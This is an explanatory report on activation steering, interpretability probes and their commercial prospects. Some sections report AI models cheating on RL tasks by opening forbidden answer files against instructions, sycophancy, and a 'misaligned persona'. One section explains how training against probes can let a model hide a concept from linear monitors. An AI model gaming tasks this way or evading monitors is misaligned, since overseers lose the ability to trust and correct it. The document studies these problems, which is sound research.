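The gate removed almost all of the measured side effects and kept nearly all of the benefit. It also kept refusals close to normal on harmless versions of the same disguised requests, which is a demanding test. However, this was a base model without the usual assistant training, and Ding and colleagues had rewritten the harmful prompts until it complied with most of them. A commercial model would refuse many more of them without steering, so the gain would be smaller. The method also has to start each suspicious request twice, which adds some delay.

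Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features by their effect, as part of the method they used to improve on AxBench's results for SAE features. But a feature that reliably produces its concept can have other effects.

Steering only under set conditions is most useful for behaviour that a company wants only occasionally. A company that wants a formal tone or short answers wants them in every conversation, so the steering is always on and conditions cannot limit its side effects. Developers then have to rely on better steering directions and lower strengths.

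### What a company would have to test

A company that wants to release a steered model to customers should first test its general ability, using more than one benchmark. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal, raising the strength from 2.5 to 3 lowered its MMLU score from 59% to 53% and its GSM8K score from 61% to 7%. A multiple-choice test can miss damage to tasks that take several steps of reasoning, and a small increase in strength can ruin a model that seemed usable. The company therefore has to test every setting it offers, including the extremes.

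General tests also miss damage confined to particular kinds of prompt. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful answers, and tested four ways of steering the models to refuse. For each harmful prompt, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same intent and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context. The paper found that a steered model could score almost the same on MMLU as before while refusing many of the harmless prompts. The methods included CAST and two others designed to be selective.

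A company can use the same approach for other behaviours. If it steers a chatbot to stop giving medical advice, it should check that the chatbot still answers questions about pharmacy opening hours and the side effects listed on a medicine packet. It has to write these test questions for its own product, because a public benchmark won't contain them.

The text itself also needs checking, and automatic detectors can miss problems because they usually look for very short answers or one word repeated many times. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the disclaimer feature in Qwen, such a detector flagged none of the 96 answers, but only 12 were free of repeated phrases and monotonous wording, compared with 89 before steering. Measuring how varied the vocabulary was, or having a person read a few dozen answers, would have caught this.

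The company should then look for changes in areas that seem unrelated to the feature, such as social bias and political opinions. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, so the company should repeat its safety tests even if the feature has nothing to do with safety.

Testing for side effects can require a very large number of answers. Anthropic's study involved 261 combinations of feature and strength. With ten sampled answers per question, running a single test of 1,000 questions on all of them would require 2.6 million answers. A company that uses one feature at one fixed strength needs only a small fraction of that, but one that gives customers ten sliders with five positions each has nearly 10 million possible combinations to test. Features can interact, so sliders that work well separately may not work well together. The company would have to test a sample of the combinations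 and limit how far customers can move several sliders at once.

Prompts and fine-tuned models need testing too, so only part of this work is extra. The better companies already have test sets for catching new mistakes after a prompt change, and they can reuse them for steering. But steering has to be tested at many strengths, and it is more likely than a prompt to damage the model's arithmetic. Conditional steering adds another component that can fail, and finding suitable layers, strengths and thresholds was the slowest part of setting up CAST. A company also has to repeat the work when it moves to a new model. A developer can change a feature in minutes, as Goodfire said, but checking for side effects takes much longer.

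## Whether steering makes a model more capable

Strong steering makes a model worse at arithmetic, but weaker or better-targeted steering could raise a test score. Claude 3 Sonnet corrected a misspelled variable when Anthropic turned down its code-error feature, and several small models followed formatting instructions more often when researchers added a vector to the prompt. Whether steering made these models more capable depends on what counts as a capability.

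### Three kinds of improvement

A model can become more capable by gaining new knowledge or a new skill. People can also get it to use an ability that it has but doesn't show when asked in the ordinary way, which is called elicitation. Or it can become more dependable, doing every time what it already does some of the time.

A single test score can't separate these. An evaluator would have to give the model each problem many times with an ordinary prompt, with the best prompt anyone can find, and with steering. The table below shows made-up numbers of successes in 100 attempts.

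| Problem | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt | Steering | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 90 | 95 | The model became more dependable |
| B | 0 | 60 | 60 | Elicitation, which a prompt also achieves |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 | New ability, or elicitation that no prompt achieved |

Problem C would be the most impressive case and the hardest to establish, because somebody may still find a prompt that works. The answers also have to be hard to guess, so written answers make a better test than multiple choice.

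Steering is unlikely to add knowledge, as Goodfire acknowledged. A vector trained on example answers might store a little of their content, but a few thousand numbers, usually the same for every question, can't hold a product catalogue. Steering could more realistically bring out abilities the model already has, or make it use them more reliably.

Making a model more reliable can matter as much as giving it a new skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. Users would call the second model more capable, even though it has no skills the first one lacks.

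### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

In 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of steering whose authors claim that it can improve a model's capabilities. They had introduced the method a year earlier, when Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine to find concept vectors from as few as 64 labelled prompts. At each layer it works as follows:

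1. The researchers run the model on prompts that they have labelled 1 if they belong to the concept and 0 if they don't, and record the activation at the last token.
2. They fit a predictor that estimates the label of an activation x from its similarity to each recorded activation z. The similarity is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where L is a constant. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts, and at first all directions count equally.
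3. At every recorded activation they calculate the gradient g, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The average of ggᵀ becomes the new M, so directions that affect the prediction count for more in the next round.
4. After several rounds, they take the direction with the most weight in M (its top eigenvector) as the concept vector for that layer.

They steer by adding these vectors at every layer, and can combine several concepts, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English.

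The method can also detect concepts, and the results suggest that a model's activations contain information that its answers don't reflect. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information, Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.0% of the time when asked, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was right 65.2% of the time. A detector that read Llama's activations was right 93.8% of the time. The gap was smaller on a similar test called FAVA, where Llama was right 54.3% of the time and the detector 68.4%.

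The comparison favours the detector, which was trained on over a thousand labelled HaluEval examples and may have picked up on how the false answers tend to be worded. The opportunity for elicitation may therefore be smaller than it looks. Recognising a false answer also doesn't supply the true one, and AxBench showed that a direction can be good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it.

Most of the steering targets in the 2025 version were languages, subjects and styles, which users can also request in a prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues cite a case where prompting alone brought out hidden knowledge. When asked directly how many people work for the BBC, GPT-3.5 replied that it didn't have the exact number, but it gave the figure in response to indirect questions. A higher score with concept vectors would therefore count as a gain from steering only if it beat the best prompt's score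 on the same questions.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

Reasoning models offer a better test, because researchers can compare each one with the base model it was trained from. Developers make reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, and training reinforces attempts that earn a high reward, such as those that reach a correct answer. In distillation, the model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model.

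*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to try several approaches, test examples and go back to earlier steps, while ordinary models worked through the steps in order. If a base model can already do these things but rarely does, steering might make it do them more often.

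Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of the two models to find out:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, on the average activations of sentences in the reasoning model's working. Each feature stood for a type of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type of step, they trained a vector in the base model. They used the places where the two models disagreed about the next token, and adjusted the vector to make the reasoning model's choice more probable. A small network set the strength.
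3. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed, the autoencoder identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking, and the software added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine pairs. MATH500 consists of competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K.

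| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K: base / steered / reasoning | MATH500: base / steered / reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 |

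Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model for the four pairs trained with RL. For the other five, which involved distillation or a mixture of both methods, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may capture the changes from distillation less well than those from RL.

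These large gains come from steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the RL pairs. The vectors' directions matter, since random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than no steering. This is the strongest evidence here that steering can bring out an ability a model isn't using.

It is much less clear that steering was necessary. The base model and the hybrid received identical prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how the base model would have done with a few worked examples or advice to check each step. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, and one with 32 billion weights that scores only 69.5% on school mathematics is probably losing some marks for reasons that a better prompt would fix. Light training is another alternative to steering. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which the smallest possible LoRA add-on recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

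The hybrid also needs to run the finished reasoning model at every token, and anyone who has that model can use it directly. Some of the gain comes from the reasoning model's guidance on which type of step to take. When the researchers kept the trained vectors but picked the type of step at random, the share of the gap that steering closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs they tested. The experiment is very informative about what training teaches, but it doesn't give a developer a cheap way to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

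### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Developers can also use steering directions during training, so that the effect remains in the weights.

In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and needs no hand-made examples. It subtracts the mean activations without the trait from the mean activations with it, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can subtract this vector to suppress the trait in a finished model, or measure activations along it to see whether the trait is growing.

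Preventative steering does the opposite and adds a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose a company has useful training conversations in which the assistant flatters the customer. To fit them, the model's activations have to move by, say, 3 units along the flattery direction, and ordinary training changes the weights until they do. If software adds those 3 units during training, the weights don't have to change to produce that shift. The company then removes the vector, and the model should keep the other things it learned from the conversations but not the flattery. Real traits may not correspond so neatly to a single direction.

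Developers want such a method because training can change a model's character in ways they did not intend. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "misaligned persona" direction. Steering towards it made the model behave worse, and steering away suppressed the bad behaviour.

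Persona vectors mainly protect a model's behaviour from its training data. Inoculation prompting is a version that uses only words. During training, the developer adds an instruction to behave badly, then removes it afterwards.

### Features as rewards

Goodfire calls its larger aim "intentional design", which SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) compares to writing software. In training, this means using a model's internal concepts to choose what it learns, instead of rewarding results and hoping it learns the right thing.

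Goodfire applied the idea to hallucinations, the false claims that models make with apparent confidence. RL needs a reward for every attempt, and checking facts is expensive if a large model has to search the web for each one. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes, the small classifiers that read activations. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, in four stages:

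1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, software asks the model, in a separate context, whether it wants to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The researchers trained them to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked examples by searching the web.
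4. RL makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely. The reward also requires the text to be readable and on topic.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its first draft. Another 13 came from fixing false claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections into an unfinished answer, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it. To get the full reduction, an operator has to keep the probes running and let the model write 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model already produced about 31% fewer hallucinations.

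The system caught 56% of the hallucinations. Of those, it corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and handled the rest badly. Retracting a claim makes the model more dependable but doesn't supply the missing fact, and correcting one uses information the model already has. Standard test scores barely changed, with MMLU falling from 69.2% to 67.2% and GSM8K rising from 72.3% to 73.0%. The model's first drafts contained about as many claims as before, so it didn't become more accurate by making fewer claims.

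Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with a prompt that asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. They used the grades to pick the best of 256 candidates. Picking with the probes instead gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. A better grading prompt might have narrowed the gap, but the result fits with other evidence that small models can hold more information about an answer than they can express in their output.

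Computing rewards with the probes was also cheap, at about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The savings could be the more important result for a company, because they make it affordable to train for qualities that are expensive to check. One reason for caution is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the final results, though the researchers also checked samples by hand.

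### Penalising cheating with a probe

Goodfire extended this approach in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 5, 2026), using internal directions to penalise cheating, sycophancy and several other behaviours during training.

The cheating experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model was given only a range that contained the target. A file called target.txt held the exact value, and the prompt included an instruction not to open it. A solution on the n-th try earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned nothing. The model could earn the full reward by reading the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

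Ordinary RL raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The instruction in the prompt did nothing to stop this. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a direction associated with forbidden actions:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, and s is the highest reading along that direction during an attempt, measured in standard deviations above the average of 32 attempts at the same problem. The multiplier λ was at most 0.4, so an attempt one standard deviation above average lost up to 0.4 of its reward. Cheating nearly disappeared, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. Using a random direction instead made no difference.

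The researchers also gave the trained models chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary RL on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

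Honest scores on chess rose by more than the drop in cheating can easily explain. Before training, the model solved about 37% of the puzzles in which it left the file alone (26 out of 70). After training with the penalty, it solved 48% to 71%. Presumably, RL on Countdown had taught it to work with files and tools more effectively. The penalty ensured that RL rewarded honest work.

A prompt would not have been enough here, since the model did not follow the one it had. A much simpler check might have been enough, because software can record whether a model opens a file. Discarding every attempt in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs, but the researchers' comparison did not include a fixed penalty for opening it. Probes should be more useful against cheating that leaves no obvious trace.

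Their sycophancy experiment is closer to that case. The open model OLMo 3 7B became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the pairs to be sycophantic. With so few bad examples to remove, filtering helped little. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the square of this quantity:

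ν = (∇s · v)(z · v)

Here s is how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, z is its activation and v is the sycophancy direction. The first bracket measures how much the preference would change if the activation moved along v. The penalty is zero if the preference wouldn't change, so the model can still represent sycophancy as long as its preferences don't depend on it.

This use of a direction inside the model kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved nearly all of the benchmark gains from training. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Preventative steering did moderately well. Inoculation prompting, which relies on prompts instead, did no better than training the model less, which reduces both sycophancy and the benchmark gains.

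The same kind of penalty greatly improved some image classifiers. In one test, all the training pictures showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the classifier relied on the background. The penalties raised its accuracy on the most difficult combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. But the researchers calculated the background direction from 64 birds shown against both backgrounds, information that was not in the ordinary training data.

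### Whether a model can learn to hide

Many safety researchers object to training on internal signals because it may ruin the tools people use to inspect a model. If training penalizes a model when a probe detects cheating, it can make cheating rarer or change the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, the developer sees a clean reading from a model that still cheats. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" to avoid implying that the model intends to conceal anything.

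Their own experiments confirm part of the objection. The risk depends on whether training calculates how each weight affects the probe's reading, which provides a direct way to lower that reading. Using the reading only as part of the reward doesn't provide such a way. The table shows how well probes recognised the behaviour after training, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

| Behaviour | Original probe before training | Original probe after training through it | Original probe after use only as a reward | New probe after training through the original |
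| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating at Countdown | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

In a longer run on harmful answers, training through the probe lowered the probe's score to 0.30, so it rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A newly trained probe could still tell the two apart.

Fel and colleagues used a small two-layer mathematical model to explain where an unwanted concept goes when they block the direction that carries it. Right after the block, the concept starts to reappear in the remaining directions at a rate of about ‖Pw‖β, where β is how useful the concept is for the task and ‖Pw‖ is how strongly the output depends on those directions. Training reinforces the concept's return as long as the concept helps to earn a reward.

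Repeatedly blocking the new direction can produce a code that linear probes can't decode. Suppose the unwanted concept u and a harmless feature c are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A network can store the product uc. Its average is zero whether u is 1 or −1, so a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, can't recover u from it. A later layer that also has c can recover u by multiplying again, because uc × c = u. In a slightly larger test network, after frequent blocking, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the concept, while a small neural network could recover it almost perfectly.

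Goodfire's researchers reply that these changes are predictable and detectable. If the concept has moved, engineers can train a new probe. If it has become a product, they can use a more complex detector or look at a later layer. They can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did, so that training can't alter the activations it reads. In the hallucination project, the reward probes worked equally well on activations from the trained and original models, which suggests that the model had learned to make better corrections instead of evading the probes.

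The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Engineers need labelled examples of the bad behaviour to train a new probe, so they have to learn about it from some other source. In the cheating experiment, the researchers tested the probes on attempts written by the original model, which shows that the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating, but not that a probe would recognise a new kind. With a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write text that the copy scores too highly. After extended training against harmful answers, models produced long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored well but were useless.

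A probe that accurately identifies correct answers can also make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify correct Countdown solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion weights. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

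Nobody has shown how any of this works on the largest models. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Goodfire tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel told him that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly. Cammarata's work at Goodfire gives this some support, estimating that about 90% of neuron responses in the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 serve one main function. But thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from earlier work on GPT-2 XL. Cleaner concepts would make probes easier to train, but a larger model may also have more ways to get around them. Fel and colleagues describe monitoring at frontier scale as an open question.

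## Whether better control makes models easier to sell

A model can earn more money without becoming more capable. The commercial case for steering depends on finer control reducing failures or fitting the model better to what a customer wants, so that more companies deploy it and pay to use it. For example, if a company can get a chatbot to keep to its house style and avoid giving legal advice, it may release a chatbot it would otherwise have kept in testing.

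### From finer control to revenue

The commercial case for steering is weakest on whether it improves control, because prompts usually control a model better. A developer who already writes decent prompts can expect a modest improvement from adding a trained steering vector, and only on a few tasks, such as keeping to a required format.

The failures that better control might prevent are common. Goodfire's first funding announcement, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* (Business Wire), cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. Contrary Research gives a similar figure for 2025, 47% of organisations.

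It is less clear that these failures keep companies from using AI. According to Contrary Research, the share of organisations using it in at least one business function rose from 55% to 72% by early 2024 and then to 78%. Failures and adoption can rise together, since companies that use AI more have more chances to see it fail, but ordinary failures evidently don't stop most companies from using it. Contrary also reports that 74% of companies had yet to show tangible value from AI in 2024, and attributes this partly to models being black boxes. That may be true, but a company can also get no value from a chatbot it controls perfectly if nobody needs the chatbot.

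When a provider charges by the token, more deployments almost always bring in more revenue, but the money may not go to the company that made the model. Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on Ember and $1.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, while Meta gave both models away. If Anthropic had sold steering on Claude, it would have earned money from both the model and the controls.

Any estimate of what steering adds to sales also has to account for what customers would have done without it. Suppose a vendor has 40 customers after losing five because its chatbot's tone was wrong. The vendor uses steering to fix the tone and all five return, which looks like a 12.5% gain. If a better prompt would have brought back four of them, steering added only one customer.

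### The precedent of InstructGPT

The strongest evidence that control can sell a model comes from training on human feedback. GPT-3 only continued text, so it might respond to a request by writing several more requests like it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, which answers the request, in three steps:

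1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning made answers with a high predicted ranking more probable.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, so the raters mostly judged answers to requests that people had actually made.

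OpenAI made these instruction-following models the default in its API in January 2022. On November 30 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way, and a million people signed up within five days. Developers had already been able to buy the API models for ten months without any comparable rush, but ChatGPT was free, ran on a newer model and let people hold a conversation on a website. Human feedback was probably necessary for ChatGPT's success, since few people would have kept talking to the original GPT-3, but nobody can say how much it contributed.

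Steering resembles this precedent in some ways. Both methods mainly change how a model uses what it has already learned, and both cost little compared with the model's initial training. Both came out of research motivated partly by safety.

The differences between human feedback and steering matter more for sales. Human feedback improved the model's default behaviour, so users did not have to adjust anything, whereas steering requires somebody to choose a feature, set its strength and check the result. InstructGPT also did better than the best ordinary alternative, a GPT-3 prompt with worked examples, while steering usually does worse than a prompt. Steering does worse partly because human feedback made models much better at following written instructions, which left less for other forms of control to fix.

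The interpretability methods most similar to InstructGPT are those that use features or probes during training, such as Goodfire's project on hallucinations, because they improve the model before the customer sees it. If interpretability makes models much easier to sell, it seems more likely to do so through these methods than through controls that developers adjust.

### What Ember's named users did

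When Goodfire launched Ember, it named three organisations already using it: Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Only Haize Labs is publicly known to have used it for steering.

Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce company, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before sending them to outside model providers. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, staff from both companies used Ember to develop and test ways of detecting names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. Rakuten then deployed the resulting probes, which is evidence of demand for monitoring. The 44 million in the title are Rakuten's monthly users in Japan, and far fewer may use its AI agents.

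Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes requirements that a laboratory test would usually leave out. The filter had to mark the exact words to delete, in English and Japanese, and Goodfire could not train it on real customers' data. The autoencoder probes beat the other probes, but a conventional fine-tuned classifier, built on a much smaller model, found as many exact items as they did and more partial ones. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running one probe can add more at almost no cost.

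Goodfire cites its collaboration with Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, as a demonstration that feature steering can probe a model for vulnerabilities. Contrary Research explains that testers can turn features up or down to provoke harmful behaviour, which helps them find the features involved in harm and refusal. They can also search for prompts that activate the harmful features, then try those prompts on models they can reach only through an API. Steering suits this work because nobody has to use the steered model afterwards, so a side effect that would rule out a customer-service chatbot might not matter.

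Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive people. Neither Apollo nor Goodfire seems to have published what Apollo did with Ember. Contrary Research says that the three early partners reported higher scores on safety benchmarks, faster audits for personal data and new scientific insights, but it doesn't say which partner reported which result. Its account also needs some caution because it dates the partnerships to before 2024, although Goodfire started in June of that year. It also says the partners used Ember on proprietary models, although Ember ran only two models, both open.

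None of this resembles the customers that Eric Ho described in 2024, who would adjust a model's brevity and technical detail for each of ten market segments. There may have been such customers, but companies don't usually announce how they set their chatbot's tone.

### Investment and usage

Goodfire raised about $207 million in 18 months.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Main stated purpose |
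| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not public | Hiring and tools for editing models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million | Research and Ember |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | Model design, scientific discovery and basic research |

Goodfire's sales pitch changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, the company claimed on Business Wire that its methods could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. In its 2026 announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it emphasised training models, monitoring them in use and learning science from them. It gave no revenue figures and said it was looking for a few select partners.

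Anthropic joined Goodfire's second funding round, which Contrary Research describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Explaining the decision in a statement published by SVDaily, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he considered essential to developing powerful AI responsibly. That reason for funding research doesn't depend on developers wanting to buy feature controls. Anthropic had apparently not taken its own steering API beyond the 2024 beta. When Goodfire named investors in 2026, it did not include Anthropic, but the list ended with "and others".

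Investment is poor evidence of demand for steering, because investors pay for what they think a company could become. They may have been betting on the team, on monitoring, on drug discovery or on a product that did not exist yet. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the largest round on February 5, and Goodfire withdrew the steering API that same month. The withdrawal doesn't prove that nobody wanted steering, because a company with $150 million to spend on something larger may close a small product even if it has loyal users.

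Neither Ember's revenue nor its number of paying customers is public. The closest thing to a usage figure comes from Contrary Research, which said in 2025 that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. Without a starting figure, it is hard to tell how much Ember was used. If it had started at one million tokens a month and tripled that six times, it would have reached 729 million a month, worth about $1,400 at the higher of its two prices.

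Ember limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. An organisation that ran Llama 3.3 70B at that limit day and night would have paid about $4,100 a month, or $50,000 a year. Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to earn $50 million a year. The limit was also low for a busy product. If each exchange with a customer took 1,000 tokens, the whole company could handle only 50 exchanges a minute. Goodfire may have agreed higher limits with large customers, but the standard terms suited experiments better than mass deployment.

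Most of the known users were researchers. More than 200 people in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a hackathon in November 2024, and Contrary Research attributes the later growth to hundreds of researchers doing fundamental interpretability work. It also says several frontier AI developers used Ember in their internal evaluations, but does not name them. *Applied Research and Growth* is a job advertisement for Goodfire's first "researcher-facing growth hire", who would build tools to show what Ember could do.

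The most direct evidence comes from Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview published with the 2026 funding round. Although she had commercial reasons to be more positive, she said the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She thought faster ways of adapting a model would clearly be valuable, but said it was not yet clear what the product would be.

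Tilde, a competing startup that had raised $8 million, also changed direction. About a week before Goodfire released Ember, Tilde released Sieve, the steering system that stopped a model from writing regular expressions. Contrary Research reports that Tilde has since turned to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train. Both companies had working steering products and chose to put their effort elsewhere, though two companies are too few to establish a trend.

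### Cheaper ways to get the same result

The obvious explanation for the weak demand is that customers can use prompts instead, which cost nothing to try and work on closed models. The makers of those models have their own interpretability teams, so they can build steering themselves if it proves useful. Contrary Research lists such in-house work among the main risks for Goodfire. That leaves outside vendors with customers who use open-weight models and find that prompts don't give them enough control.

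Steering and prompting may also be more alike than the sales pitch suggested. Mark Bissell, an engineer at Goodfire, told Latent Space that colleagues had related the strength of a steering vector to the number of examples in a prompt. They could use steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt needed before a model's safety training failed. Deng added that the two methods are formally equivalent in the limit. A customer who can get the same change either way has little reason to choose steering, which ties her to one model.

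That tie is a serious drawback for customers who, as Ho reported, want to keep moving to newer models. With each new model, every customer has to find suitable features again and repeat the tests for side effects. This work may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of a new autoencoder. Vibhu Sapra, who co-hosted the Latent Space interview, said training one costs thousands of dollars, though it presumably costs more for the largest models.

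People want to adjust a chatbot's personality, and the large vendors have let them do it in words. In 2023 OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT, which the user writes once and the software includes in later conversations. In 2024 Anthropic gave Claude a choice of styles, such as formal or concise. Users could also upload samples of their writing, and Claude would write a description of the style that they could edit.

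OpenAI added preset personalities, including a cynic and a robot, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It attributed them to the model's improved "steerability", by which it meant how well the model follows instructions about its behaviour. Later that year it let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, a coarse version of the sliders Ho had imagined. OpenAI has not explained in detail how these controls work. Training probably contributes to them, but there is no sign that they use feature steering. They don't need it, because software can turn a slider's position into a sentence in the prompt.

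This approach helps the vendor because the same setting can carry over to the next model. For most users, "a bit warmer" is also precise enough. Steering would have to offer something they would notice and miss if it were removed, and they probably wouldn't miss being able to make the conversational tone exactly 20% warmer.

Steering does at least work on large models. Bissell demonstrated it live on Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. He strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang while the model was looking for a bug in some code. Within seconds it was calling the code "massive for real", and it could still use its tools. He said his team had also found features for conciseness and for the choice of programming language. But a prompt could also have asked for slang, and one of the hosts said that how steering would be used in production was still to be determined. Deng said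 Goodfire did not want steering to be useful only for style, and that something like expert legal reasoning would need much more sophisticated methods.

### Buyers who need more than a prompt

A bank or hospital might value control more than a typical app developer. It may have to show an auditor which settings it used, prove that they stayed the same and explain why the model gave a particular answer. A steering edit is easy to record because it consists of a feature number, a strength and a model version, and an engineer can reapply it exactly. Steering also stays in effect throughout a long conversation, while a model may stop following an instruction partway through.

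Contrary Research describes settings such as "70% friendly, 50% concise, and 80% professional". An auditor with a record of these settings would still need test results to know how "70% friendly" affects the answers, just as they would with a prompt. A prompt is also easy to store and compare, and a compliance officer can read it without understanding autoencoders.

One of Ember's published examples comes close to meeting a regulatory need. Developers could stop a model from giving biographical details about real people by turning down features related to celebrities. The altered model described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character". A company worried about privacy or defamation might want this control, but the information remains in the model's weights and might reappear in response to a different question. Goodfire presented the example as a demonstration, and no company is publicly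 known to have used it in a product.

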